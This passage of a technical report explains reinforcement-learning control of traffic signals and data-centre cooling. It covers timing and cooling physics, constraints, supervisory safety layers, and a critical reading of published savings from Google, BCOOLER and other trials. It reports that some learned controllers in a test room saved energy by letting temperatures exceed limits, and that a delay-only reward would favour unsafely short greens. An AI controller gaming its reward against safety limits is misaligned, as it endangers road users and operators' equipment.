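# Reinforcement learning for traffic signals and data-centre cooling: reliability, fallback and human override

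## Traffic signals, data-centre cooling and what a learned controller does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program takes actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to score better over time. Its uses include timing traffic signals and running the cooling plant in data centres, the buildings that house the servers behind online services. Both jobs involve many small decisions, made seconds apart at a road junction and often minutes apart in a cooling plant. The obvious quantity to score is road users' delay at a junction and electricity use in a cooling plant. A learned controller is a control program whose decisions come from a model trained on data or in simulation. Simpler controllers already do both jobs, and much of that older equipment stays in place when a learned one is installed.

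### The signalised junction

A traffic signal divides time at a junction into phases, each serving one or more movements, such as the through traffic on the main road and the pedestrians who cross alongside it. A complete run through the phases is a cycle. The part of the cycle given to one phase, its green plus the intervals that end it, is the split, or green split. These definitions follow National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual*, the current American handbook. A full-sized American junction has eight phases in two parallel sequences called rings. Both rings must cross certain barriers in the cycle together, which keeps conflicting streams from getting green at the same time.

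Each green has a minimum and a maximum length. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, the 2008 predecessor of that handbook, lists a minimum of 10 to 15 seconds and a maximum of 50 to 70 seconds for through traffic on a main road with a speed limit above 40 mph. The minimum gives drivers time to react and matches what they expect; a shorter green risks rear-end crashes. The maximum keeps one stream from holding the junction while others wait. It also limits the disruption from a failed detector, which normally reports a vehicle continuously.

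After the green comes the yellow, which warns drivers that their right of way is ending. A short red clearance interval often follows, in which the old phase is already red and the next one is not yet green. Many people call this "all-red", loosely, because the interval belongs to one phase and not to the whole junction. Engineers work out both intervals from the physics of a stopping car. On a level road:

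yellow + red clearance = (t + v/2a) + (W + L)/v

Here t is the driver's reaction time, v the approach speed, a the braking deceleration, W the width of the junction and L the length of a vehicle. The bracket on the left gives the yellow time, which is long enough to cover one safe stopping distance, and the last term gives the time to drive clear. With the values that FHWA cites (t = 1 second, a = 10 feet per second squared, L = 20 feet), an approach at 30 mph to a junction 70 feet wide needs 3.2 seconds of yellow and 2.0 seconds of red clearance. Pedestrian times are calculated in a similar way. Crossing 60 feet at 3.5 feet per second takes 17 seconds, after a walk signal that normally lasts at least 7 seconds. The controller holds the parallel green until the pedestrians' time has run out, even if that exceeds the maximum green for vehicles. None of these calculations depends on how busy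 the junction is, so traffic counts are no reason for a learning program to change these times.

Controllers can vary the length of the greens and sometimes their order. Fixed-time control repeats a preset plan, usually with different plans for different hours and days. It needs no detectors, so detector faults don't affect it. Actuated control applies simple rules to data from detectors, which register vehicles or pedestrians. A green continues while vehicles keep arriving within a set gap of one another, and ends when the gap grows too long or the green reaches its maximum. Adaptive control keeps adjusting the timings themselves to measured or predicted traffic; SCATS and SCOOT are two widely deployed systems. To coordinate signals along a road, engineers also set an offset, the time lag between one signal and a common clock. According to FHWA's *Signal Timing on a Shoestring*, the only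 coordination settings in most systems are cycle length, offset and split, while individual junctions have a much longer list of their own settings.

Learned controllers are a form of adaptive control. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, criticise researchers for often comparing these controllers only with fixed-time plans, although actuated control is the prevailing practice and is harder to beat.

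### How heat leaves a data centre

Almost all the electricity that a server draws ends up as heat. Fans pull cool air through the servers from a cold aisle in front of the racks to a hot aisle behind them. The air comes out warmer by anywhere from 10 °F (about 6 °C) to more than 40 °F (about 22 °C). It then passes through an air-cooling unit, a cabinet with fans and a coil of pipes, where chilled water in the coil absorbs the heat, and returns to the cold aisle. The warmed water flows to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine that moves the heat into a second loop of water. This loop carries the heat to outdoor cooling towers, where evaporation releases it to the atmosphere. In mild weather the towers can provide some or all of the cooling without the chiller, which engineers call free cooling.

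The most important limit is the temperature of the air entering the servers. *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024), a US government guide, gives a range of 18 to 27 °C, as recommended by ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. Even equipment in the strictest class may run at up to 32 °C, but manufacturers test whether it functions in that wider range, not how reliably.

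Racks of AI chips give off more heat than air can easily carry, which is changing the start of this route. NLR's *High-Performance Computing Data Center Cooling System Energy Efficiency*, a US national laboratory's account of its own supercomputing hall, reports that operators require liquid to take up at least 90% of the heat. The server-hall controllers described below all control airflow, so they would need new tests before anyone relied on them for such racks.

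Cooling's share of a data centre's electricity is uncertain. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put it at 30 to 40% of a large data centre's energy. McCord, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Data Center Capacity and Reducing Grid Impact*, report that power usage effectiveness, the ratio of the whole facility's energy to that of its computing equipment, has stalled at around 1.55 to 1.59. At 1.57, everything except the computing equipment uses about 36% of the total, and that share includes electrical losses as well as cooling. The upper end of the 30-to-40% range therefore looks too high for an average site.

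An air-cooling unit has two main adjustments, its fan speed and the opening of its water valve, and a feedback rule called a PID loop controls them automatically. The loop compares a measurement with a setpoint, a target value such as the temperature of the air leaving the unit, and corrects in proportion to the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing (hence proportional, integral, derivative). Chillers have setpoints and loops of their own. The building management system, the software that supervises the plant, chooses the setpoints and decides which machines to switch on. It follows a sequence of operations, a set of rules that engineers base on experience and basic physics. Loops that run independently can work against each other. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google server hall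 where some units could settle into doing little while others ran at full capacity to compensate, so another layer of software had to rebalance them.

### State, action, reward and constraint

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) argue for learned control because engineers struggle to write a sequence of operations that comes close to optimal in all conditions. There are too many possible combinations of setpoints, and the best one depends heavily on weather and load. The rules also do not adapt as the plant ages.

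Reinforcement learning treats the plant as a Markov decision process. At each step the controller reads a state, the list of numbers that describes the plant at that moment. It takes an action and receives a reward, and the plant moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the odds of each new state depend only on the present state and action, and not on the earlier history. Real sensors never capture quite that much, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge of their own. The policy is the rule by which the controller turns what it observes into an action. The aim of training is a policy that makes the expected value of

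r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The value function gives the expected size of this sum from a given state, provided the controller sticks to a given policy. A close relative, the action-value function, gives it for a given state and a given first action. With a good estimate of that function in hand, control reduces to picking the action with the highest value.

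A constraint is a limit that the controller must respect while it pursues the reward. An action constraint limits the command itself, and software can enforce it before the command goes out. An observation constraint limits a future measurement, such as the water temperature an hour later, which the controller can only predict. Two published designs illustrate these terms. The second involves chiller plants that served a university and a mixed commercial building, but its method comes from Google's work on its own data centres.

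| | One junction (Kwesiga and colleagues) | One chiller plant (Luo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| State | Vehicles in each of ten lanes; seconds of green so far for each of eight phases | 50 readings: temperatures, flow rates, which machines are on |
| Action | The next pair of compatible phases, out of eight pairs | 12 values: setpoints and on/off commands |
| Time between decisions | Varies; the next moment at which a phase may change | 5 minutes |
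| Reward | Minus the summed delay of all vehicles, as a fraction of 300 seconds each | Minus the plant's energy use over the 5 minutes |
| Action constraints | Minimum green, clearance intervals, barriers | Upper and lower bounds |
| Observation constraints | None | 24 limits on future readings |

At the junction, one neural network (the actor) gives each of the eight phase pairs a probability, and a second (the critic) estimates the value function. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate and limits how much the policy can change in one update. Before the actor's choice takes effect, the software checks which pairs the timing rules allow at that moment and gives the others a score too low to be selected, so the controller does not have to learn the minimum green time.

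Every five minutes, the chiller plant's controller generates 100,000 candidate actions that satisfy the action constraints. A group of neural networks, trained on the same data from different starting points, predicts the energy use and the 24 constrained readings for each candidate. The controller uses the spread among these predictions as a measure of uncertainty. It discards a candidate if a predicted reading plus a multiple of the spread exceeds its limit. From the remaining candidates, it usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use after a similar penalty for uncertainty. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method's weak point is its reliance on a correct prediction model to keep the plant within its observation limits.

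### Simulators, logs and the live plant

Traffic researchers mostly train controllers in simulators such as SUMO, which moves individual vehicles through a model road network. Training can take thousands of simulated runs, with many bad decisions that would be unacceptable on a real street. The resulting policy is fitted to the simulator's traffic, which may differ from real traffic. Kwesiga and colleagues, for example, trained on a hypothetical junction with no right turns and left SUMO's driver behaviour at its default settings.

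Zhan and colleagues doubt that a faithful simulator of data-centre cooling is practical, because server loads keep shifting and the air in a hall behaves in complicated ways. They use offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns only from the existing controllers' logs. These logs cover a narrow range of behaviour, and outside that range the action-value function can overestimate an action's value. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value will then tend to choose overestimated actions. The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to the logged behaviour, which limits how much it can improve on the old controller.

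Google has trained a controller on a real plant, so Zhan and colleagues also go too far in calling this nearly impossible. Lazic and colleagues let their program explore a working server hall for about three hours by nudging fans and valves at random, within a safe range taken from past operation and with a cap on each change. They then compared models built from different data. A model trained on those three hours ran the hall at an average cost of 110 (in their combined units of power and water), against 118 for a model trained on a week of logs from the PID loops, 56 times as much data. The loops had held everything so steady that the logs contained little information about what happens when a fan speeds up. A third model, trained on three hours of data without deliberate exploration, averaged 140. Each controller ran for only about a day, but the order stayed the same when the researchers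 compared periods with similar server load and water temperature. This gives some weight to the finding that a few hours of deliberate exploration can be more useful for training than a much longer log of normal operation.

Luo and colleagues train their controller first on past data, then retrain it every day on all data up to the day before. At some steps the controller explores, favouring candidate actions whose predicted outcomes are more uncertain, provided they pass the constraint checks. A buyer should ask whether a product keeps learning in this way after installation or runs a fixed policy, since the two need different supervision.

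### Planning with a model instead

Model-predictive control, the main rival technique, uses a model of the plant to make a new plan at every step. In the hall that Lazic and colleagues ran, the model predicted the next temperatures and air pressures from the last five readings, the recent fan and valve commands, the heat from the servers and the temperature of the incoming water. Every 30 seconds, an optimiser searched for the sequence of commands that would keep the predictions near their setpoints at the lowest cost, within limits on each command. The system carried out only the first step, then measured and planned again, which corrected for errors in the model.

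Standard reinforcement learning does its heavy computing beforehand, producing a policy that responds almost instantly but gives engineers no explicit forecast to inspect. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) compares it with model-predictive control on practical grounds. Model-predictive control readily handles constraints and changed circumstances and has a strong theory of stability, but it needs a lot of computing while it runs and a model suited to optimisation. Reinforcement learning can use almost any kind of input and learn from any simulator that runs offline. However, it is hard to guarantee that it will satisfy constraints, it needs retraining when the task changes, and it performs poorly in conditions unlike its training data. The guarantees for model-predictive control apply to the model, and the real plant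 may differ from it.

Luo and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because, they argued, model-predictive control needs a detailed physical model of every building. Lazic and colleagues' results weaken that argument, since their model-predictive controller used a simple linear model that it learned in an afternoon. The two labels are also applied loosely. Lazic and colleagues call their system a reinforcement-learning agent, and Luo and colleagues' chiller controller searches through candidate actions at every step, much as a planner would. For a safety review, the name of the method matters less than where the limits are set. In the chiller controller they are in a filter outside the trained networks, so an operator could tighten one without retraining.

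### Above the local controller

Most learned controllers use supervisory control, which means they choose timings or setpoints while a local controller runs the lamps, pumps and fans. The local controller consists of on-site hardware and rules, and it can reject a command. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026), a simulation study of bus priority, uses a typical arrangement for a junction, in which the learned controller requests a green phase every four seconds. The local controller switches only if the current green has lasted at least 20 seconds, ends it at 50, and inserts the yellow itself. If it rejects a request, the request lapses and the learned controller must send another four seconds later. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the learned controller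 controls less. It sets the length of each green, between 15 and 60 seconds, but the order of the phases and the yellow are fixed. On a street, a separate signal monitor also checks the lamps for conflicting greens.

Both studies use a three-second yellow, which by the stopping-distance formula suits an approach speed of about 25 mph, and the bus-priority study has no red clearance. On a faster road, such a controller needs proper yellow and red-clearance intervals. Each phase change then takes longer than it did in training, so a policy that learned to switch often may perform worse than it did in simulation.

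Google's data centres follow the same pattern at a slower pace. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cloud program that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and sends back the actions it predicts will use the least energy. The local control system checks these actions against its own limits before carrying them out, and operators can return the plant to the on-site rules at any time. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues worked on, the building management system can also modify an action before it reaches the equipment, so the plant may receive a different command from the one the learned controller issued.

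The controllers described by Lazic and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues are exceptions, because they set fan speeds and valve openings directly, replacing the PID loops that did so before. This allows a program to coordinate dozens of units at once, but if its commands stop or go wrong, no PID loop will hold the temperature unless the installer has provided a way to switch back to it.

The layers also serve different goals. Delay and energy are totals, so a controller that does badly in one hour can make up for it in the next, but a good average doesn't undo a collision or a burnt-out server. The two goals can conflict even over a setting as small as the minimum green. FHWA's 2008 manual cites simulations by Lin in which delay was lowest with a minimum below four seconds, far less than the 10 to 15 seconds that drivers on a fast main road expect. A controller rewarded only for reducing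 delay would have reason to choose such a short minimum. Cooling has the same problem, because warmer air saves energy and the setpoint that uses the least energy is therefore right at the temperature limit. Van Geet and Sickinger suggest a setpoint of 25 to 26 °C under a 27 °C limit to leave some room for error.

Designers disagree about where to specify the protective goal. Zhan and colleagues put it in the reward, as a penalty for each temperature sensor equal to a weight times ln(1 + e^(T−ρ)), where T is the reading and ρ is its threshold. The penalty grows smoothly as the reading approaches and passes the threshold. Before weighting, it is 0.13 two degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 2.1 two degrees above it. Their controller ran for 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre without a violation, but a large enough saving on fan power could in principle outweigh the penalty.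 Luo and colleagues considered penalties but rejected them because they found it very hard to get specific figures for how bad a given violation would be. Gasparik and colleagues were more cautious than either group. They kept their controller to a deliberately narrow operating range and accepted that it would save less energy.

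## Learned control of data-centre cooling in real buildings

Published savings from learned cooling control in real buildings range from about 6% to 40%, but the percentages measure different things. The table below gives the details needed to interpret them in five cases: which equipment the program controlled, what controlled that equipment in the comparison period, and which energy use the researchers counted. Google announced the first case in 2016. The second is its successor, a cloud program that controlled cooling plants directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports its savings. The other three are the experiments by Lazic and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Zhan and colleagues. The Zhan experiment ran during 2024, and the other four cases are old by the standards of this field.

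| Case | What the program controlled | Compared with | What the saving refers to | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Plant settings, as advice to staff | The same site with the advice switched off | Cooling energy | Up to 40% |
| Gamble and Gao | Plant settings, directly | The plants' past performance | Energy per unit of cooling | 12%, rising to about 30% |
| Lazic and colleagues | Fans and valves in one server hall | PID loops, in a different week | Cost of the air-cooling units' power and water | 6% and 9% |
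| Luo and colleagues | Setpoints and on/off commands in two chiller plants | Rule-based control, on alternate days | Chiller-plant energy | 9% and 13% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fans and valves in two server rooms | PID loops, on selected days | Air-cooling units' energy per unit of server energy | 14 to 21% |

Field results like these are scarce. *Reinforcement learning for data center energy efficiency optimization* (Kahil, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies on cooling and on scheduling computing work, and found a lack of real-time validation and no standard measures for reporting savings. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) sorted 28 studies of control methods by where the researchers had tested them. Eighteen tested only in simulation, and five tested on physical hardware or in a working facility. One person sorted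 the studies from their abstracts, so the counts are approximate.

In *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) use a computer model to calculate that Frontier, an American supercomputer, could cut its cooling energy by 27.8%, even with limits on how fast the pumps may change speed. This saving has not been measured on the real system, where the pumps run at fixed speeds.

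### From advice to direct control

In Google's 2016 system, people carried out every change. Google trained a group of neural networks on logs from thousands of sensors to predict a site's average future power usage effectiveness (PUE). Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could check whether a recommendation would push the plant past its limits.

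Google described the saving both as "up to" 40% of cooling energy and as a consistent 40%. It published a graph of a one-day test at one site, during which staff turned the recommendations on and later off. Comparing the two within a day keeps the equipment the same and the weather similar, but cannot show how the savings vary across the seasons.

According to Google, the 40% cut in cooling energy amounted to a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1. Cooling must therefore have made up roughly three-eighths of the overhead. At a site with a PUE of 1.20, that cut in overhead would lower the PUE to 1.17 and reduce total electricity use by 2.5%.

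In January 2026, Data Centre Magazine (2026) repeated these figures but described the 15% as an improvement in PUE itself. That is impossible at a site with a PUE below about 1.18, because the result would be below 1, and a building cannot use less energy than the computers inside it. The magazine also says the system has been in use across Google's global fleet since 2016, but in that year Google reported a test at a live data centre and plans for a wider roll-out.

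Google's operators asked for the change to direct control. According to Gamble and Gao, the program's recommendations had taught the operators some useful practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines instead of fewer, but took too much effort and supervision to carry out. The operators wanted similar savings without the manual work, so Google let the program send its commands straight to the plant, with eight safety mechanisms around it. The savings percentages for the recommendations leave out this work, and a plant whose staff are too busy to follow them will save less than the test did.

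The new system started out 12% better than the plants' historical performance and was around 30% better nine months later. Google measured this in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling (about 3.5 kW of heat removed), which accounts for changes in heat load but not weather. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million examples between September 2017 and July 2018.

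They reported no comparison plant, though, and other causes are possible, including the season. The period included a winter but not a full year, and Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, praised the program for using winter conditions to produce colder water than normal. The 30% is an average, on a different measure, for a program that Google had deliberately kept to a narrow operating range, so it doesn't mean that the system got worse after 2016.

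Writers disagree about whether any of this was reinforcement learning. Google did not use the term in either announcement. In a February blog post, when Google had announced only the advisory version, Irpan (2018) found only two candidate production uses of deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses neural networks), one of them Google's data-centre project. When direct control followed in August, Electronics Cooling (2018), a trade publication, described the algorithm as reinforcement learning. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, will not count the system as reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control.

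The best evidence that Google used reinforcement learning comes from Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google. They call their core algorithm "similar" to the one that controls cooling in Google's data centres. The differences they list are that their plants have several chillers, which multiplies the possible actions and constraints, and that demand in a commercial building changes more often. This is not the confirmation that Rawat wants, but it comes from people close to the work and makes it likely that the 2018 controller used reinforcement learning in the same sense as theirs. The 2016 system is less likely to have done so, because Google described networks that learned from existing logs and did not mention exploration.

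### Choosing setpoints for a chiller plant

Luo and colleagues worked with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, to test their chiller-plant controller, BCOOLER, on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each step, BCOOLER reads 50 observations and searches up to 100,000 combinations of 12 commands.

For each candidate, an ensemble of networks predicts the plant's average power over a fixed period ahead. The networks also predict the highest value that each of the 24 readings with a limit will reach in that period, or the lowest value if the limit is a minimum. Luo and colleagues used a fixed period instead of a discount factor partly because facility managers found it easier to understand.

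A candidate stays in contention only if, for every limited reading,

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the mean of the networks' predictions, σ is their standard deviation, u is the limit, and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 10 °C and the networks predict 9.4 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. With α = 1 the left side comes to 9.8 and the candidate passes. With α = 2 it comes to 10.2 and the controller discards the candidate, although the mean prediction has not changed. An action that the networks have seldom seen tends to produce more disagreement among them, so it needs a wider margin.

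Because all the networks learn from the same data, they can agree closely on a wrong answer, and the rule then sets a small margin when the plant needs a large one. Luo and colleagues also used hand-written rules for the chillers and adjusted the constraints with Trane as the work went on. They did not let BCOOLER control the order in which the chillers take turns, because operators can change that order only every few weeks and its effects are far too slow for a model that looks a short way ahead.

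Luo and colleagues started with less than a year of logs from the old rule-based controller, and many of its commands had never varied. Lazic and colleagues had the same problem with PID logs. Networks trained on such logs often made predictions from the plant's state alone, without using the commands. These networks could predict past data well but were useless for choosing actions, so Luo and colleagues wrote tests to detect them. They came to prefer data collected while BCOOLER was in control, even though the plant produced only about 300 examples a day and its managers expected the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks.

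The trial had the most careful design of the five cases. BCOOLER and the rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days for about three months at each site, so both operated in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. The researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each change of controller, because the plant was still adjusting from the previous day's settings. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load, and weighted the results by how much time the plant had spent in each condition.

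BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other, and stayed within the limits about as often. Both controllers sometimes broke the limits, partly because the researchers had set some of them too tightly at first. An ordinary plant might save more, since engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers while preparing the sites for the trial.

BCOOLER saved some energy by making the cooling towers work harder. It sometimes produced colder water for the chillers than the old rules would have, which used more electricity in the towers but saved more in the chillers. Metering the chillers alone would have overstated the saving, but Luo and colleagues counted the whole chiller plant. They did not count the fans that blow cooled air through the buildings, which might have to run harder if a controller saved energy by supplying warmer water.

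The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. Luo and colleagues suggest that a controller has few choices when machines run close to full capacity. An operator in a hot climate, or with a plant already running near capacity, can expect smaller savings than the average figures.

The savings also grew during the trial, as they had at Google. Luo and colleagues list more data, software fixes and the arrival of autumn as possible explanations, but do not claim to know which mattered most. The rise in Google's savings from 12% to 30% could also have had causes other than more data.

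### Fans and valves in the server hall

Lazic and colleagues ran their model-predictive controller in Google's server hall for one day and compared it with a week of the existing PID loops. Both aimed for the same difference between the temperature of the air leaving each cooling unit and that of the water entering it. They used only readings close to the targets, about 74% of the data for each controller, and compared periods with similar server load and water temperature.

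The new controller averaged 117 on the cost function it was designed to minimise, and the PID loops averaged 142. The PID loops did better when the load was light and the water cold, at 95 against 106. The new controller's advantage was largest with heavy load and warm water, where it averaged 129 against 188. This fits the explanation that the loops work against each other, since poor coordination adds more to the cost function when every unit has to work hard.

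The dollar saving, which that cost function does not measure, was 6%, or 9% for a second version that controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly. Jadhav and Liu cite a "17.9% cost reduction", which matches the fall in the cost function. They also say Lazic and colleagues criticised Google's 40% figure for lacking peer review. Lazic and colleagues did not, and they cited DeepMind's work as proof that improvement was possible.

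Lazic and colleagues say they would need longer experiments to measure the saving precisely. Faster setup of new server floors may be a more certain benefit. They report that configuring the cooling of a new floor typically took weeks, whereas their controller needed a few hours of exploration. The controller kept learning afterwards, but only from readings that its model had predicted badly, so that data from long uneventful periods did not outweigh the more informative readings.

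Zhan and colleagues ran a learned controller for much longer, in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China whose servers belong to a large video-sharing site. Their state has about 80 numbers, and with 11 cooling units there are 22 actions, a fan speed and a valve opening for each. The reward at each step is

r = r₀ − β₁Σf³ − β₂Σln(1 + e^(T−ρ)) − β₃Σo − β₄Σln(1 + e^(L−λ))

Here f is a unit's fan speed and o is its valve opening. T is a temperature reading in a cold aisle, with threshold ρ, and L is the temperature of the air leaving a unit, with threshold λ. The sums run over all units or sensors, r₀ is a constant that keeps the reward positive, and the β values are weights.

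Fan speed is cubed because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. Slowing a fan by 10% therefore saves about 27% of its power. Coordinating the fans saves energy because several at moderate speed use less power than a few at full speed. The valve term stands for the energy that the rest of the plant uses to supply cold water. Zhan and colleagues chose all the weights so that each term had a similar size in the logs, so the valve term's weight is not based on a measurement of that energy.

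The logs covered 20 months for Room A and 15 for Room B at five-minute intervals, which is little data for a system of this size. The model includes some physics to make better use of that data. It represents sensors and cooling units as points in a network and links those that are close together, so it does not have to learn from the logs that a unit mainly affects its own surroundings. It also learns to predict how the room's state changes over the next step and how that change would run in reverse. Training penalises the model when the two changes do not cancel out. Heat in a real room does not flow backwards, so this penalty is best understood as a consistency check that filters out models which fit the logs by accident.

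The policy then learns to choose actions with a high estimated value. Training penalises it for departing from the logged actions and for choosing actions on which the forward and reverse rules disagree. The second penalty lets the researchers rely less on the first, which usually keeps an offline method close to the old controller's behaviour. Before a command reaches a cooling unit, the software averages it with the previous four. This prevents jerky movements, but a sudden change in the policy's output takes 20 minutes to reach the fans in full.

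At first, the data centre's operator let the researchers control only four units in each room and left the others on their PID loops. After good results, the operator let them control six, and finally all the units (11 in Room A and 10 in Room B). The next table shows the energy use of all the cooling units in a room as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

| Control (all dates 2024) | Room A | Room B |
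|---|---|---|
| PID loops only, 5 and 6 May | 4.42%, 4.32% | 6.03%, 6.04% |
| Four units learned, 7 to 9 May | 3.62 to 3.68% | 5.16 to 5.19% |
| Six units learned, 23 to 29 September | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| All units learned, 24 hours in November (A), 55 hours from 30 October (B) | 3.40% | 4.85% |

In Room A, the cooling units' energy use fell from 4.42% to 3.40% of the servers', so the learned controller saved energy equal to about 1% of what the servers used, or roughly 6 kW in a room whose servers draw about 580 kW. Zhan and colleagues report this as a saving of up to 21% "in the DC cooling system", and they also put cooling at 30 to 40% of a large data centre's energy. Multiplying the two figures gives a saving of 6 to 8% of the site's electricity, which is too high because the 21% applies only to the units in the room. If cooling took 30% of the site's total, it would equal at least 43%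 of the servers' energy, and the units in Room A would account for only about a tenth of that.

Most of the saving came when the program took over the first four units. If all 11 units in Room A used similar amounts of power, those four must have cut theirs by nearly half. This is plausible because, by the cube rule, a fan has to slow by only about a fifth to cut its power that much. Later extending the program to every unit gave it much more control over the room but brought a fairly small further saving.

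The choice of days leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. Zhan and colleagues selected periods with similar server loads, but the PID days were in May and the full-control days in autumn, when other conditions may have differed. Measuring from the 4.42% day would have given 23% instead of 21%, so they did not choose the baseline most favourable to the program. They also ran two 14-day tests in Room B, first with the learned controller on four units from 17 June, then with the PID loops from 2 July. The learned controller had the lower ratio at every level of server load, and its advantage grew as the load rose. In both rooms the ratio also dropped when the program took over all the units in autumn, while server load and water temperature stayed steady. These results are good evidence that the program saves fan energy, but alternating days, as in the BCOOLER trial, would have given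 a firmer estimate of how much.

The researchers did not count the chillers' energy. The learned controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which could shift some energy use from the room to the plant that supplies the water. The researchers checked the speed of the chilled-water pumps and the temperature of the water arriving at the units, and neither changed noticeably. The chillers must also remove much the same amount of heat as before, since nearly all of it comes from the servers. A large rise in chiller energy is therefore unlikely, but the saving is small enough that a modest rise would matter. If the chillers serving Room A drew 100 kW, a 6% rise would cancel the saving.

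Zhan and colleagues' controller kept the cold aisles below 25 °C for 2,000 hours. For much of that time, however, PID loops still ran most of the units in the room and could have compensated for the controller's mistakes. The full-control runs in the table, with no PID loops left in the room, lasted only 24 and 55 hours. When the load on one rack dropped sharply and rose again, the controller adjusted its unit promptly, while a neighbouring unit on a PID loop kept its fan at the same speed.

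The researchers could not experiment with less proven methods in the data centre, so they built a test room with 22 servers and a single air conditioner. They ran each method for six hours under the same conditions at each of three server loads, with a stricter limit of 22 °C. Two learned methods saved energy but let the cold aisle get too warm. They were CCA, an earlier reinforcement-learning method designed for data-centre cooling, and conservative Q-learning, a widely used offline method. The name "conservative Q-learning" could mislead a buyer, because "conservative" refers to how the method estimates the value of actions missing from its data, not to how it controls temperature. Zhan and colleagues' own controller never exceeded the limit, even though it too treats temperature only as a penalty in the reward.

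They also tried multiplying the weight on the cold-aisle penalty by five and by ten. Energy use barely changed and the aisle stayed below the limit each time, so the result does not seem to depend on the particular weight chosen. But the test room had a different kind of cooling unit, and the controllers there adjusted a temperature setpoint instead of fans and valves. The study is good evidence that a learned controller can overheat a room while appearing efficient, but it does not show how often this would happen in a full-sized hall.

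### What is in service in 2025 and 2026

There is much less public information about current use than the number of announcements suggests. Rawat, who surveyed field uses of reinforcement learning in March 2026, found few with adequate documentation. The only cooling entry in his table of confirmed deployments is BCOOLER, which he lists as a field trial. He does not include Zhan and colleagues' work, although it used closed-loop control in a working data centre, meaning that the program's commands went to the equipment without a person carrying them out.

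Google's 2018 system was also closed-loop, and Gamble and Gao, who helped to build it, reported that it was running in multiple data centres. In 2026, Data Centre Magazine described a system in constant use across the company. This description is weak evidence for what Google's plants run today, because the magazine repeats the 2016 savings and gets one of them wrong.

The clearest case in China is still Zhan and colleagues' trial, which ended in December 2024. Global Data Solutions, which supported the trial and employs four of the authors, helped pay for the research. The team is also recruiting on its project page for a start-up in industrial AI. The method may therefore reach the market, and its developers have a commercial interest in the results.

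Meta has also worked on learned cooling. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a post by the company's engineers, "Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization". The citation shows that Meta took up the method, but not whether the controller is in routine service or how much it saves. Ullah and colleagues mention another very large operator that uses predictive models to tune cooling setpoints and detect unreasonable operating conditions. Such models can either advise staff or control a plant directly, so this does not show closed-loop control either.

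The supplier Phaidra has a direct link to Google's work through its co-founder Jim Gao, who co-wrote the 2018 announcement. *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, a podcast page from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, credits his first pilot at Google with "a 40% energy savings". The original figure was a 40% saving in cooling energy alone, which at an efficient site amounts to a few per cent of total electricity. The result also came from Google's own plant and staff, not from a Phaidra customer.

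A buyer should therefore ask a supplier for measurements from a site with a similar plant and climate, and for proof that the program controlled the equipment there rather than advising its operators. If the supplier has none, most operators could run a trial like BCOOLER's, because the existing controller stays in place and runs the plant every second day. The meters should cover the chillers, towers, pumps and fans together, and the buyer and supplier should agree on how to compare the results before any come in.

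## Learned control of traffic signals on real streets

Learned controllers have run traffic signals on real streets since 2020, but there is less public evidence on how well they work than there is for data-centre cooling. Most published results come from simulation. A few suppliers and researchers have tried reinforcement learning on real streets. Other systems are labelled "AI" but use a different method or do not disclose one.

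### State, action and reward at a junction

In *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulate five junctions in Taoyuan, Taiwan. The controller's inputs resemble those in Kwesiga and colleagues' design. They are the current signal phase, how long it has lasted, and the number of vehicles in each lane near the junction.

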